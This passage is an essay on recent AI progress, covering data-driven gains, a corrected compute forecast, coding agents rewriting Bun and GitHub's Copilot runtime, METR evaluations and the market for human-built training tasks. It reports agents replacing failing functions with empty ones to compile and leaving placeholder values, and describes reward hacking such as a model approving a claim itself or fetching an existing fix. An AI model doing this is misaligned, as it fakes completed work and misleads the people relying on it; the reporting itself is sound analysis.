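The other explanation for fast software progress is that developers found better training data. Early language models learned from lightly filtered web pages. Developers later selected and rewrote their data and used other models to generate more, and the largest companies spent billions of dollars a year on it. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests that knowledge.

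Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published recipe for building a model and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained networks using different combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 operations. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved efficiency 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe improved it 3.7-fold.

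If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to 44 times. Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, so they must overlap. That yearly rate is about half of the 3 times found by Ho and colleagues. Patel and Han suggest that small experiments miss improvements whose main benefit is to make very large training runs possible. They also expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

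Gundlach is less convinced that the data itself improved so much. Karpathy matched GPT-2 with less than a third of the text, but OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same small dataset many times over, so a larger dataset of the same quality would also have helped. Gundlach guesses that better data at a fixed size gave a 2- to 4-fold gain over the period, and that the rest came from using data more sensibly.

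Some of the gain attributed to data comes from uncounted compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance for about 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so this looks like a more than 30-fold gain. But somebody had to train the teacher first, and distillation does not help a developer surpass the best existing model.

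Data probably explains recent progress better than scale does, since models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. This fits Rodney Brooks's point that learning shifts human work instead of removing it, in this case to choosing and preparing examples.

### A forecast with one wrong number

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report that became the best-known forecast of human-level AI. She estimated how much training compute such a system would need, using biological comparisons such as the computing power of the brain. She then estimated that developers would have that much effective compute in the 2050s.

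*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) examines why that date now looks about twenty years too late. Cotra was nearly right about the price of computing and how much companies would pay for it. Her largest error was assuming that software would improve by 30 per cent a year. Later data from Epoch AI put the rate at 200 per cent, a tripling every year.

She had acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had spent less time on software than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's estimate of a 16-month halving time. She thought progress on a narrow, well-defined task would overstate progress towards general AI, so she used a rate equivalent to halving about every 32 months. But AlexNet's task was easy by then, and efficiency had improved faster on harder tasks.

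A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the error mattered. Suppose that human-level AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020 and that all growth rates stay constant.

| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates for compute and software | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Cotra's rate for compute, software at 3 times | 8.3 times | 13 |
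| Epoch AI's rates for both | 10.7 times | 12 |

Correcting the software rate alone moves the forecast nine years earlier, and correcting the compute as well moves it only one more year. Cotra's full model gave later dates than this sketch because its growth rates changed over time. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

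Cotra assumed that software would improve more slowly than hardware, which is close to the error that the software bottleneck argument encourages, though she did not think software would stop progress. She also entered the rate of software improvement as a single number, although it was the input she knew least about. A range would have given more weight to early dates, and her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

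The corrected forecast could instead overestimate progress if compute stops growing. Suppose developers need a thousand times more effective compute than they have. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, they get there in about three years. If compute stays fixed and software still improves threefold a year, they need a little over six years. If most of that improvement depended on scale, and software at a fixed scale improves only 1.6-fold a year, they need almost 15. Whitfill and colleagues account for this in their forecast by making software progress depend on investment in compute, so that when investment slows, software progress does too. Uncertainty about how much software progress depends on scale also affects estimates of how far AI researchers could speed up progress with no new hardware.

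## AI that writes software, 2021 to 2026

Learning from data reduced how much code an AI system needed, but people still wrote almost all of it until after 2021, when language models trained on public code learned to write programs. By late 2026 these models could work on a program for days with little help, so people no longer had to write a great deal of software themselves, contrary to the programming-effort premise. It is less clear how much faster this made programmers overall.

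### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model connected to a computer by a program. The model only produces text. The program runs any commands in that text, such as commands to open a file or start a test, and adds the results to what the model reads next.

Suppose a shop's website crashes whenever a customer chooses 29 February as a delivery date. An agent might go through these steps:

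1. It searches the code for "delivery" and opens the file that handles dates.
2. It writes a test that requests 29 February, and runs it to confirm the crash.
3. It edits a line that assumes every February has 28 days.
4. It runs all the shop's tests. The new test passes, but an old one fails because the invoicing code relied on the same line.
5. It reads the error message, corrects the invoicing code and runs the tests again.
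6. When every test passes, it submits the change for a person to review.

Good tests can matter as much as a good model, because an agent can try again when a test catches a mistake. If each attempt at a change has a 70 per cent chance of being right and the tests catch every error, the agent will succeed within four attempts more than 99 per cent of the time. If the tests catch none of the errors, the agent stops after its first attempt and 30 per cent of its changes are wrong.

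Lanier complained that one wrong character can stop a whole program. This often helps an AI agent, because the error message shows where to look for the mistake.

### From short exercises to week-long tasks

In 2021, OpenAI's Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on public code, solved 28.8 per cent of 164 short programming exercises on its first try, while GPT-3 solved none. In SWE-bench, a harder test from 2023, models try to fix real problems in open-source projects, and a fix counts if the project's tests then pass. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Automating AI Research* that the best score rose from about 2 per cent at the test's launch to 93.9 per cent in 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the newer one comes from a subset of problems that people had checked for fairness. OpenAI said in February 2026 that this subset was no longer a useful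 test, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates time horizons instead. It fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks that take people from seconds to days, and finds the task length at which the rate falls to 50 per cent. Clark lists the results up to early 2026. The last row of the table comes from the summary of METR's November update in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

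| Date | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra | About a work week |

The horizon grew from 30 seconds to 12 hours in about four years, a 1,440-fold increase, or ten and a half doublings. By November it was doubling every 3.6 months.

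The recent values are very uncertain, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast had underestimated software progress, now worked at METR. In January she had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours, about a work week, as a high estimate. By March this forecast already seemed much too low to her.

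In March, METR (2026) also warned that its results increasingly depended on choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake had cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. METR added much longer tasks for the November update, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

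Doubling the time a task takes people does not always make it harder for models by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. The tenfold rise in time horizon between GPT-4 and o1 was therefore easier to achieve than it looks. This doesn't affect the growth since then, most of which came from longer tasks.

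A more serious problem is that ordinary work differs from METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data implied and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam tested extrapolations based on other benchmark scores, so METR's direct measurements may be closer to the truth. Still, the gap is too large to assume that a model with a week-long horizon can take over a week of somebody's job.

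### Programmers with and without AI

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI affects the speed of experienced programmers. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 per cent interval of 2 to 39 per cent.

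The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. For a task that would take two hours without AI, this is equivalent to spending 2 hours 23 minutes with AI and believing it took 1 hour 36 minutes.

This is much better evidence than a survey of satisfied users, but it covers a narrow case. The developers knew their projects so well that they had little to gain from help, and they accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The best models they used had a time horizon of only about an hour.

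METR started a larger trial later in 2025. Developers from the first trial finished tasks in about 18 per cent less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited developers saved only about 4 per cent. Many participants did not submit tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the largest gains.

By late 2026 METR was trying a study design that did not require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Anthropic had released the two models about four months apart, so the tools were improving quickly. But this was a pilot on a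 single task with an easily measured result, and it did not test how either group would have done without AI.

### Rewriting Bun and GitHub's Copilot software

Companies used to avoid rewriting large programs because a rewrite could take a year or more and often gave users nothing new. In 2026, several companies used AI agents to rewrite large programs.

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects most such mistakes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, explains how he used agents to translate the program in 11 days:

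1. He spent about three hours with Anthropic's model Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. One agent wrote each translation, two looked for mistakes and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong.
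3. The compiler found about 16,000 errors. Up to 64 agents worked through them at once.
4. Agents ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and Sumner merged the new version once all of them passed.

According to his log, agents added about 758,000 lines of code in the first nine hours. None of it worked yet, and getting it to work took most of the remaining time.

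Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and supplied a pre-release version of Fable 5, so he had a reason to present the project favourably. He also reports its false starts. Early on, for example, agents sharing a copy of the code kept undoing each other's work.

GitHub took a more gradual approach with the program that runs its Copilot coding agents. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the engineer in charge, Stephen Toub, moved it from TypeScript to Rust one component at a time while the team shipped 135 releases. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports 128 separate code submissions, with automated tests and human review.

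| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 535,496 (old code) | Over 800,000 (new code) |
| Time | 11 days | 14.5 weeks |
| Lines per calendar day | 48,700 | 7,900 |
| Cost of AI use | $165,000 | $120,000 |
| Cost per line | 31 cents | 15 cents |
| Estimated time by hand | Three engineers for a year | A team for one or two years |

GitHub advertised its Rust rewrite of the Copilot runtime as the work of one engineer, Toub, and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other programs. Toub estimated that he spent about three weeks on it.

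Sumner's estimate for doing the job by hand comes to 750 person-days at 250 working days a year, or about 710 lines per person per day. With agents, one engineer produced 68 times as many lines per day. The estimate is only a guess, and METR's first trial showed how badly programmers can misjudge the time AI saves. But even if the job would have taken a sixth as long by hand as Sumner thought, the gain would still be more than tenfold. Brooks's forecast that no single development would bring a tenfold gain only covered the years up to 1996, so this doesn't refute it, but it does count against his claim that no development is ever likely to.

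### Why translation suits agents

In a translation, the old program already defines most of what the new one must do, and working that out is what Brooks called the essential difficulty. If people still do all the essential work at their old speed, a 68-fold gain is possible only if accidental work makes up at least 98.5 per cent of the job. That share is plausible for Bun, but it is far above the half or less that Brooks assumed for programming in general.

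Bun also had unusually good tests. They made more than a million checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so they worked on both versions. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* quotes a similar result from Epoch AI, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help. Epoch thought the job would take an engineer weeks.

AI that works quickly on well-tested programs may be slower on others. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a target of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", and argues that it is dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a program of several million lines within months. The Bun port ran at nearly 1.5 million lines a month, so the target is achievable. But an old tax or banking system may have few tests, and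 there may be nobody left who knows why it works as it does. Engineer's Codex similarly argues that agents miss the hidden behaviour of old programs.

New programs are harder still, because there is no old version to compare them with. Agents can write them quickly. OpenAI reported that three engineers produced a new product of about a million lines in five months, starting with no human-written code. That is about 6,700 lines a day, close to GitHub's rate, though the total includes documentation and internal tools. The line count doesn't show whether the product needed a million lines.

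### Shortcuts and defects in AI-written code

Lanier suspected that machines writing code might take the same shortcuts as hurried programmers. The record since then partly supports him, but agents have also reversed bloat.

The new Bun is 2 to 5 per cent faster than the old one on Sumner's benchmarks and about 20 per cent smaller on Linux and Windows. When he packaged the same project 2,000 times with each version, the old one ended up using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. Jovanović reports that GitHub's new software ran 3 to 6 times as fast as the old version in its standard configuration, by GitHub's own measurements. These programs improved because their owners wanted them faster and more reliable, and agents made the work affordable. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before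 agents.

The Bun port weakens the part of the bloat premise that concerns legacy code. Sumner recalled that until very recently a project like Bun could not switch languages once it had chosen one. Lanier had argued that whatever changes fast in a computer system can't change very much. Agents replaced all of Bun's Zig code in 11 days, but Sumner asked them to keep its behaviour the same, so the port is only a partial counterexample to Lanier's claim.

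Agents working on the port also took the kind of shortcut that Lanier described. While translating one part of Bun, they put in a temporary number, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real one, but nobody replaced it before the merge. The temporary number cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects. At another stage, Sumner asked for code that would compile, and agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones.

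Sumner counted 19 bugs that the port introduced, all since fixed, and 128 old bugs that it fixed. One of the 19 involved a line that both checked a result and did necessary work. Zig ran the line in every version of Bun, but Rust removed it from the released version and kept it only in the test version, which still worked.

*Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026) uses the port to warn that passing tests can prove little. It cites a count of 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, stretches of Rust code where the compiler allows operations whose safety it cannot check. By Sumner's figures, they cover about 4 per cent of the code, and most are a single line. Some are unavoidable because Bun relies on libraries in other languages, but the criticism is still fair because memory safety was the main reason for the port.

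Most of the broader evidence on quality is older. GitClear, a company that analyses code, examined 211 million changed lines and found that copied lines rose from 8.3 per cent of changes in 2021 to 12.3 per cent in 2024. Moved lines, a sign that programmers are reorganising old code, fell from about 25 per cent to under 10 per cent. Programmers were adopting AI in those years, but GitClear could not tell which lines AI had written, so other causes are possible.

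CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, compared 470 proposed changes to open-source projects in late 2025. It found an average of 10.8 problems in each change written with AI and 6.5 in each of the others. The company has an interest in finding problems and used its own product to find them. The changes written with AI may also have involved different kinds of tasks from the others.

Maintainers, who look after a project's code, can judge better than tests whether a change will cause trouble later. In early 2026 METR asked several maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They would have rejected about half, though the models that wrote the changes dated from 2024 and 2025.

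FrontierCode 2.0, a test that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades code changes by whether a maintainer would accept them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1 per cent, in a comparison that Anthropic published in November. FrontierCode and SWE-bench use different tasks, so the gap between 49.1 per cent on FrontierCode and 93.9 per cent on SWE-bench does not measure code quality alone. The gap is still a good reason not to treat a high score on automatic tests as proof that maintainers would accept the code.

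### Specifying and checking

If people had to read all the new code, reading would soon take longer than writing. A careful reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, for GitHub's 800,000 lines. Jovanović notes that nobody did this. On OpenAI's project, each engineer would have had to review about 2,200 lines a day, which would take more than five hours at that rate. besthub.dev's *Can AI Agents Build a Million‑Line Codebase in One‑Fifth the Time?* reports that human checking became the bottleneck there, so the team let agents do more of it by giving them access to the product's screens and logs.

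Sumner's work also changed. He read much of the code himself, but when he found a recurring mistake, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting each case. When agents began writing long comments to excuse their workarounds, he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

The limit on productivity therefore depends on how much of this work agents can take over. If people spend 40 per cent of a project specifying and checking, agents that do everything else instantly make the project only 2.5 times as fast. If agents also take over three quarters of the specifying and checking, the limit rises to 10 times as fast.

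AI models have made more progress with checking software than with deciding what to build. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. Yet the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

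These results cover only one year's models, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every few months. But even the successful rewrites used a good deal of earlier human work. Bun's agents did most of their own checking, but they used tests the project had built up over about five years.

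## Human experts and hand-built training tasks, 2023 to 2026

Material like Bun's tests is also useful for training models. From 2023 on, AI companies bought it on a large scale, paying programmers, doctors and lawyers to write tasks, example answers and scoring rules. The strongest modern version of the hand-coding premise is based on this work. People no longer enter the knowledge itself, but if a model becomes good at a kind of work only after people have built exercises for it, AI can advance no faster than people can build those exercises.

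### From photo labels to scoring criteria

Deep learning depended on human labour from the start. ImageNet's creators paid nearly 50,000 people in 167 countries to sort its photographs, hiring them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Most adults could make each judgement in seconds.

Training chat models required people to judge whole answers. For InstructGPT, a 2022 version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, about 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers. OpenAI then trained a second model to predict their rankings, and used it to score far more answers than the contractors could have read. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

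Models trained on such ratings became good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work, according to ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such check existed for financial analyses or advertisements, so AI companies paid professionals to write one.

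The article follows Katya, a former content marketer who found work through Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI. She and several hundred others wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and nobody told her whose model she was training. Mercor said about 30,000 professionals worked through the company each week. Advertised pay went as high as $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

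Writing such criteria brings back part of Feigenbaum's bottleneck, because Katya had to explain what made an answer good, as the experts behind expert systems once did. But she only had to describe how to recognise good work, and the model still has to learn how to produce it.

### Building one training task

A reinforcement learning environment is a task with an automatic or rubric-based score, on which a model trains by trial and error. Suppliers also use the word for the simulated software in which the task takes place. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, interviewed 18 people who build or buy environments. Filing an expense report is one of the office tasks they mention, and an invented version shows the steps:

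1. Engineers build a working copy of a company's expenses program and fill it with made-up employees, receipts and rules.
2. An accountant writes the task: "File Maria's expenses for the Lyon trip." The receipts are for a hotel (€210), a train (€95) and a dinner (€52). The company pays at most €40 for dinner, so the right total is €345.
3. The accountant and an engineer write the scoring rule.
4. They let a model try the task many times, to see whether it is too easy or too hard and whether the model can get points by cheating.

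| What the scoring program checks | Points |
|---|---|
| The claim is for the right employee and trip | 2 |
| The hotel is entered at €210 and the train at €95 | 3 |
| The dinner is entered at €40 | 3 |
| Nothing else in the system has changed | 2 |

Suppose the model makes eight attempts. In six it copies the receipts without reading the dinner rule and gets 7 points. In the other two it reads the rule and gets all 10. The average is 7.75, so a common training method makes the choices in the two good attempts more likely, in proportion to the 2.25 points by which they beat the average, and the choices in the other six slightly less likely. Nobody has to show the model where the rule is. But if all eight attempts had scored 7, the model would have learned nothing from them.

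Training tasks have to be hard but possible for the model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2 per cent success rate, the chance of at least one success is about 73 per cent in 64 attempts and 92 per cent in 128.

The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. If the scoring program checked only for the words "claim approved", the model might approve Maria's claim itself. In programming tasks, models have looked up a later version of the code that already contained the fix. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to rule out such tricks.

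Even careful people make mistakes in scoring rules. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it examined from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked programming test it later gave up, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on AI data companies. Flawed scoring rules make test results misleading, and in training tasks they teach the model the wrong thing.

### What the work costs

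Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a task at roughly $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. One copy can serve hundreds of tasks. If a $300,000 copy serves 300 tasks that cost another $1,000 each, each task costs $2,000 in total.

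Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that buyers should pay more for training tasks, because a bad task wastes the computing power used to train on it. Barber and Denain cite the company's estimate of about $2,400 of computing per task. Mechanize sells tasks, so it would benefit from higher prices, but its reasoning is sound. Saving $500 on a task makes little sense if the model learns nothing from $2,400 of computing.

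Nobody has published a full count of environments. ForkLog reports that one supplier, Turing, had built more than 1,000, including copies of Airbnb and Excel. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive Foody (2026) writes that another supplier, Deeptune, spent two years copying hundreds of business applications before Mercor bought it.

Revenue gives a better idea of the scale. Surge AI, a supplier that built a well-known set of 8,500 school maths problems for OpenAI, took in more than $1 billion in 2024, according to AI Engineer, and $1.4 billion in 2025, according to *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026). Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent of that $614 million came from companies that make AI models, according to *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies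 on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein). Sacra estimates that by the end of October Mercor’s revenue was running at $3 billion a year, four times the rate ten months earlier.

Figures for the laboratories' spending are much less consistent. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing, puts the company's actual spending on programming and computer-use environments at tens of millions a year. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says that OpenAI expected to spend less on training data than the $500 million a year it was then paying. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to EconoTimes'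 *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, but that figure covers all kinds of data.

Computing still costs far more than training environments. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, so even a billion-dollar budget for environments would be about 5 per cent of that.

### Patel's dilemma

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thought this spending showed what the laboratories really expected. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he argued that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, without rehearsing every program they might use, there is no point in training them beforehand to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If they won't learn this way, he argued, human-level AI is not close.

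He found the same problem in robotics. A person can quickly learn to do useful work with an existing robot by remote control, so the hardware is good enough. Companies have to record dishwashing and laundry in a thousand homes because they have no software that learns as fast as a person.

He also described a dinner with a biologist who had been deciding whether each dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point, because a laboratory can hire a person without building one training program for its own way of preparing slides and another for the next small task.

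Some people had told Patel that office skills were a detour, because the same kind of training would produce an AI researcher that could work out how to make machines learn like people. He found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve that problem. He added that automating AI research does not require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides.

The PowerPoint remark is the weakest part of his case. A laboratory that needs income may teach its model to make slides because customers will pay for them this year, just as Cycorp sold services to fund its research. A similar objection applies to the dilemma. A laboratory that thinks models might learn on the job in two years can still earn back the price of a thousand spreadsheet tasks before then. So the spending shows that models couldn't learn on the job in 2025, but it is weak evidence of when the laboratories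 expected that to change.

Patel gave a better answer to the objection that training a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He agreed that this is true for browsers and other common tools, but argued that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. Foody, who has the opposite interest, agrees that models lack this knowledge, and his company, Mercor, sells companies tests built around their own procedures.

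Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* divides American work into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. If each of those tasks needed 100 training tasks at $2,000 apiece, building them would cost about $3.8 billion, and computing would add $4.5 billion at Mechanize's figure. The large laboratories could afford that. But if 1,000 companies each needed their own full set, the total would be more than $8 trillion. This calculation is rough and the figure of 100 is invented, but with any similar number, laboratories could afford to cover general skills by hand and could not afford to cover the particular ways every company works.

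Patel still expected human-level AI within a decade or two. He thought AI's ability to learn on the job would improve gradually, perhaps reaching a human level in 5 to 10 years.

### Millidge and the return of expert systems

Patel quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who had argued in August 2025 that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Millidge compared Llama 2 with Qwen3, and also pointed to the money that laboratories paid suppliers and to exact copies of popular websites. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, he called this a large-scale return of the expert-systems era. Experts now write out their thinking in thousands of examples for a model to imitate, instead of programming it directly.

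This made him expect human-level AI slightly later. He thought a system that needed so much prepared practice must lack some central ability to learn, and that covering every human skill this way would be slow, extremely expensive and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

Millidge acknowledged that he was relying on experience and had no detailed evidence. He proposed an experiment to test his claim, and Patel and Han later ran a very similar one, in which newer data helped more than newer designs.

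That result supports Millidge's claim about data but not his comparison with expert systems. Nearly all the datasets in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* were selections of web pages. The later ones were larger and better filtered, in some cases by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han did not test examples written by experts. The 12-fold gain they measured therefore came mostly from automatically sorting text that people had written for other reasons, which is nearly the opposite of hand-coding.

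The case for expert work is stronger for the later stages of training. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its models improved through later training alone. That training needed tasks, but it also used much more computing power than before, and the history of these models doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

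### Do skills transfer?

Hand-built tasks would be a much smaller obstacle if each one also taught the model things its author had not put in. Surge tested this with CoreCraft, a simulated customer-support department. AI Engineer reports that training there improved a model's results on tasks it had not practised and on benchmarks made by others. Surge has an interest in that result because it sells environments, but the test was the right one, since a model that had only memorised its exercises would not have improved on other people's benchmarks.

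Other evidence suggests that transfer depends on the subject. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities. Patel and Han found something similar with ordinary text. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did worse on fairly easy English questions than models trained on an older, much smaller collection of web pages. Patel and Han suspected that little of the specialised material helped with such questions, though they expected the Pile to give better results in larger training runs.

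Builders can also design tasks so that skills carry over from one to another. A researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should share skills and range smoothly from easy to hard. A model that at first fails a hard task every time may begin to succeed after practising easier ones, and can then learn from the hard task too.

### Models that make their own training data

Another reply to Millidge is that models can write much of the data themselves. An early success was phi-1, a small programming model that Microsoft released in 2023 after training it on filtered code and on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It had 1.3 billion parameters and solved 50.6 per cent of a set of 164 short programming exercises. OpenAI's Codex, with 12 billion parameters, had solved 28.8 per cent of the same set. But phi-1 learned from a larger model, so its results show that synthetic data can pass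 on an existing ability to a smaller model, but don't show that it can create a new one.

A person writes the expenses task once, the model attempts it 128 times, and the scoring program picks out the successful attempts. Developers can also use these as examples when they train another model. If 3 of the 128 succeed, developers get three worked solutions that no person had to write. These solutions can be better than anything the model produces reliably, because the program discarded the 125 failures.

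Without a reliable check, synthetic data can make training data worse. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), on the hidden side of the Chinese data trade, describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed through so many subcontractors that the price per item fell to 1.5 to 3 yuan. The supplier prepared the first 5 per cent carefully and padded the rest. Synthetic data was one of the usual kinds of padding.

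AI can also help build the environments, which would weaken the hand-coding premise most of all, but the results were poor as of early 2026. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that most builders had AI write copies of websites, and that these were too buggy to be useful. In METR's November update, the newest models still could not design a useful test of AI, which is a closely related job.

Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. Those salaries don't include pay for the experts, who are contractors. The experts receive about two thirds of Mercor's revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's financial documents. AI may have taken over much of the administration, but it had not replaced the experts.

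### The comparison with Cyc

A training task costs 30 to 300 times as much as a Cyc assertion, which cost nearly $7 on average. Some evidence supports both figures, but the items aren't equivalent, because an assertion records one fact while a task lets a model practise reading, planning and arithmetic together.

If Mercor's contractors earned $100 an hour on average, which is only a guess, two thirds of the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 (about $410 million) would pay for about 4 million hours of work, or 2,000 person-years. The Cyc project used that much labour over four decades. AI companies have far more money for this work than Cyc had, so even if progress does require people to enter expertise by hand, it need not be as slow as Cyc was.

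A falling price would have shown that Cyc was starting to learn for itself. The price of training tasks is less informative, because the tasks keep getting harder. One researcher suggested replacing a task with a harder one once the model succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. A laboratory could therefore pay more per task every year even as its models learned faster and faster.

Lenat expected each entry to make the next one easier, and to some extent it did, since his staff could copy and edit old entries. But they still had to make every new entry themselves. Training tasks are closer to the pump-priming Lenat hoped for, because practice on easy tasks lets a model start learning from hard ones it could not do before. The evidence for this is mostly practitioners' accounts, supported by the CoreCraft result, and nobody has published a measurement of how much each thousand tasks reduces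 the need for the next thousand.

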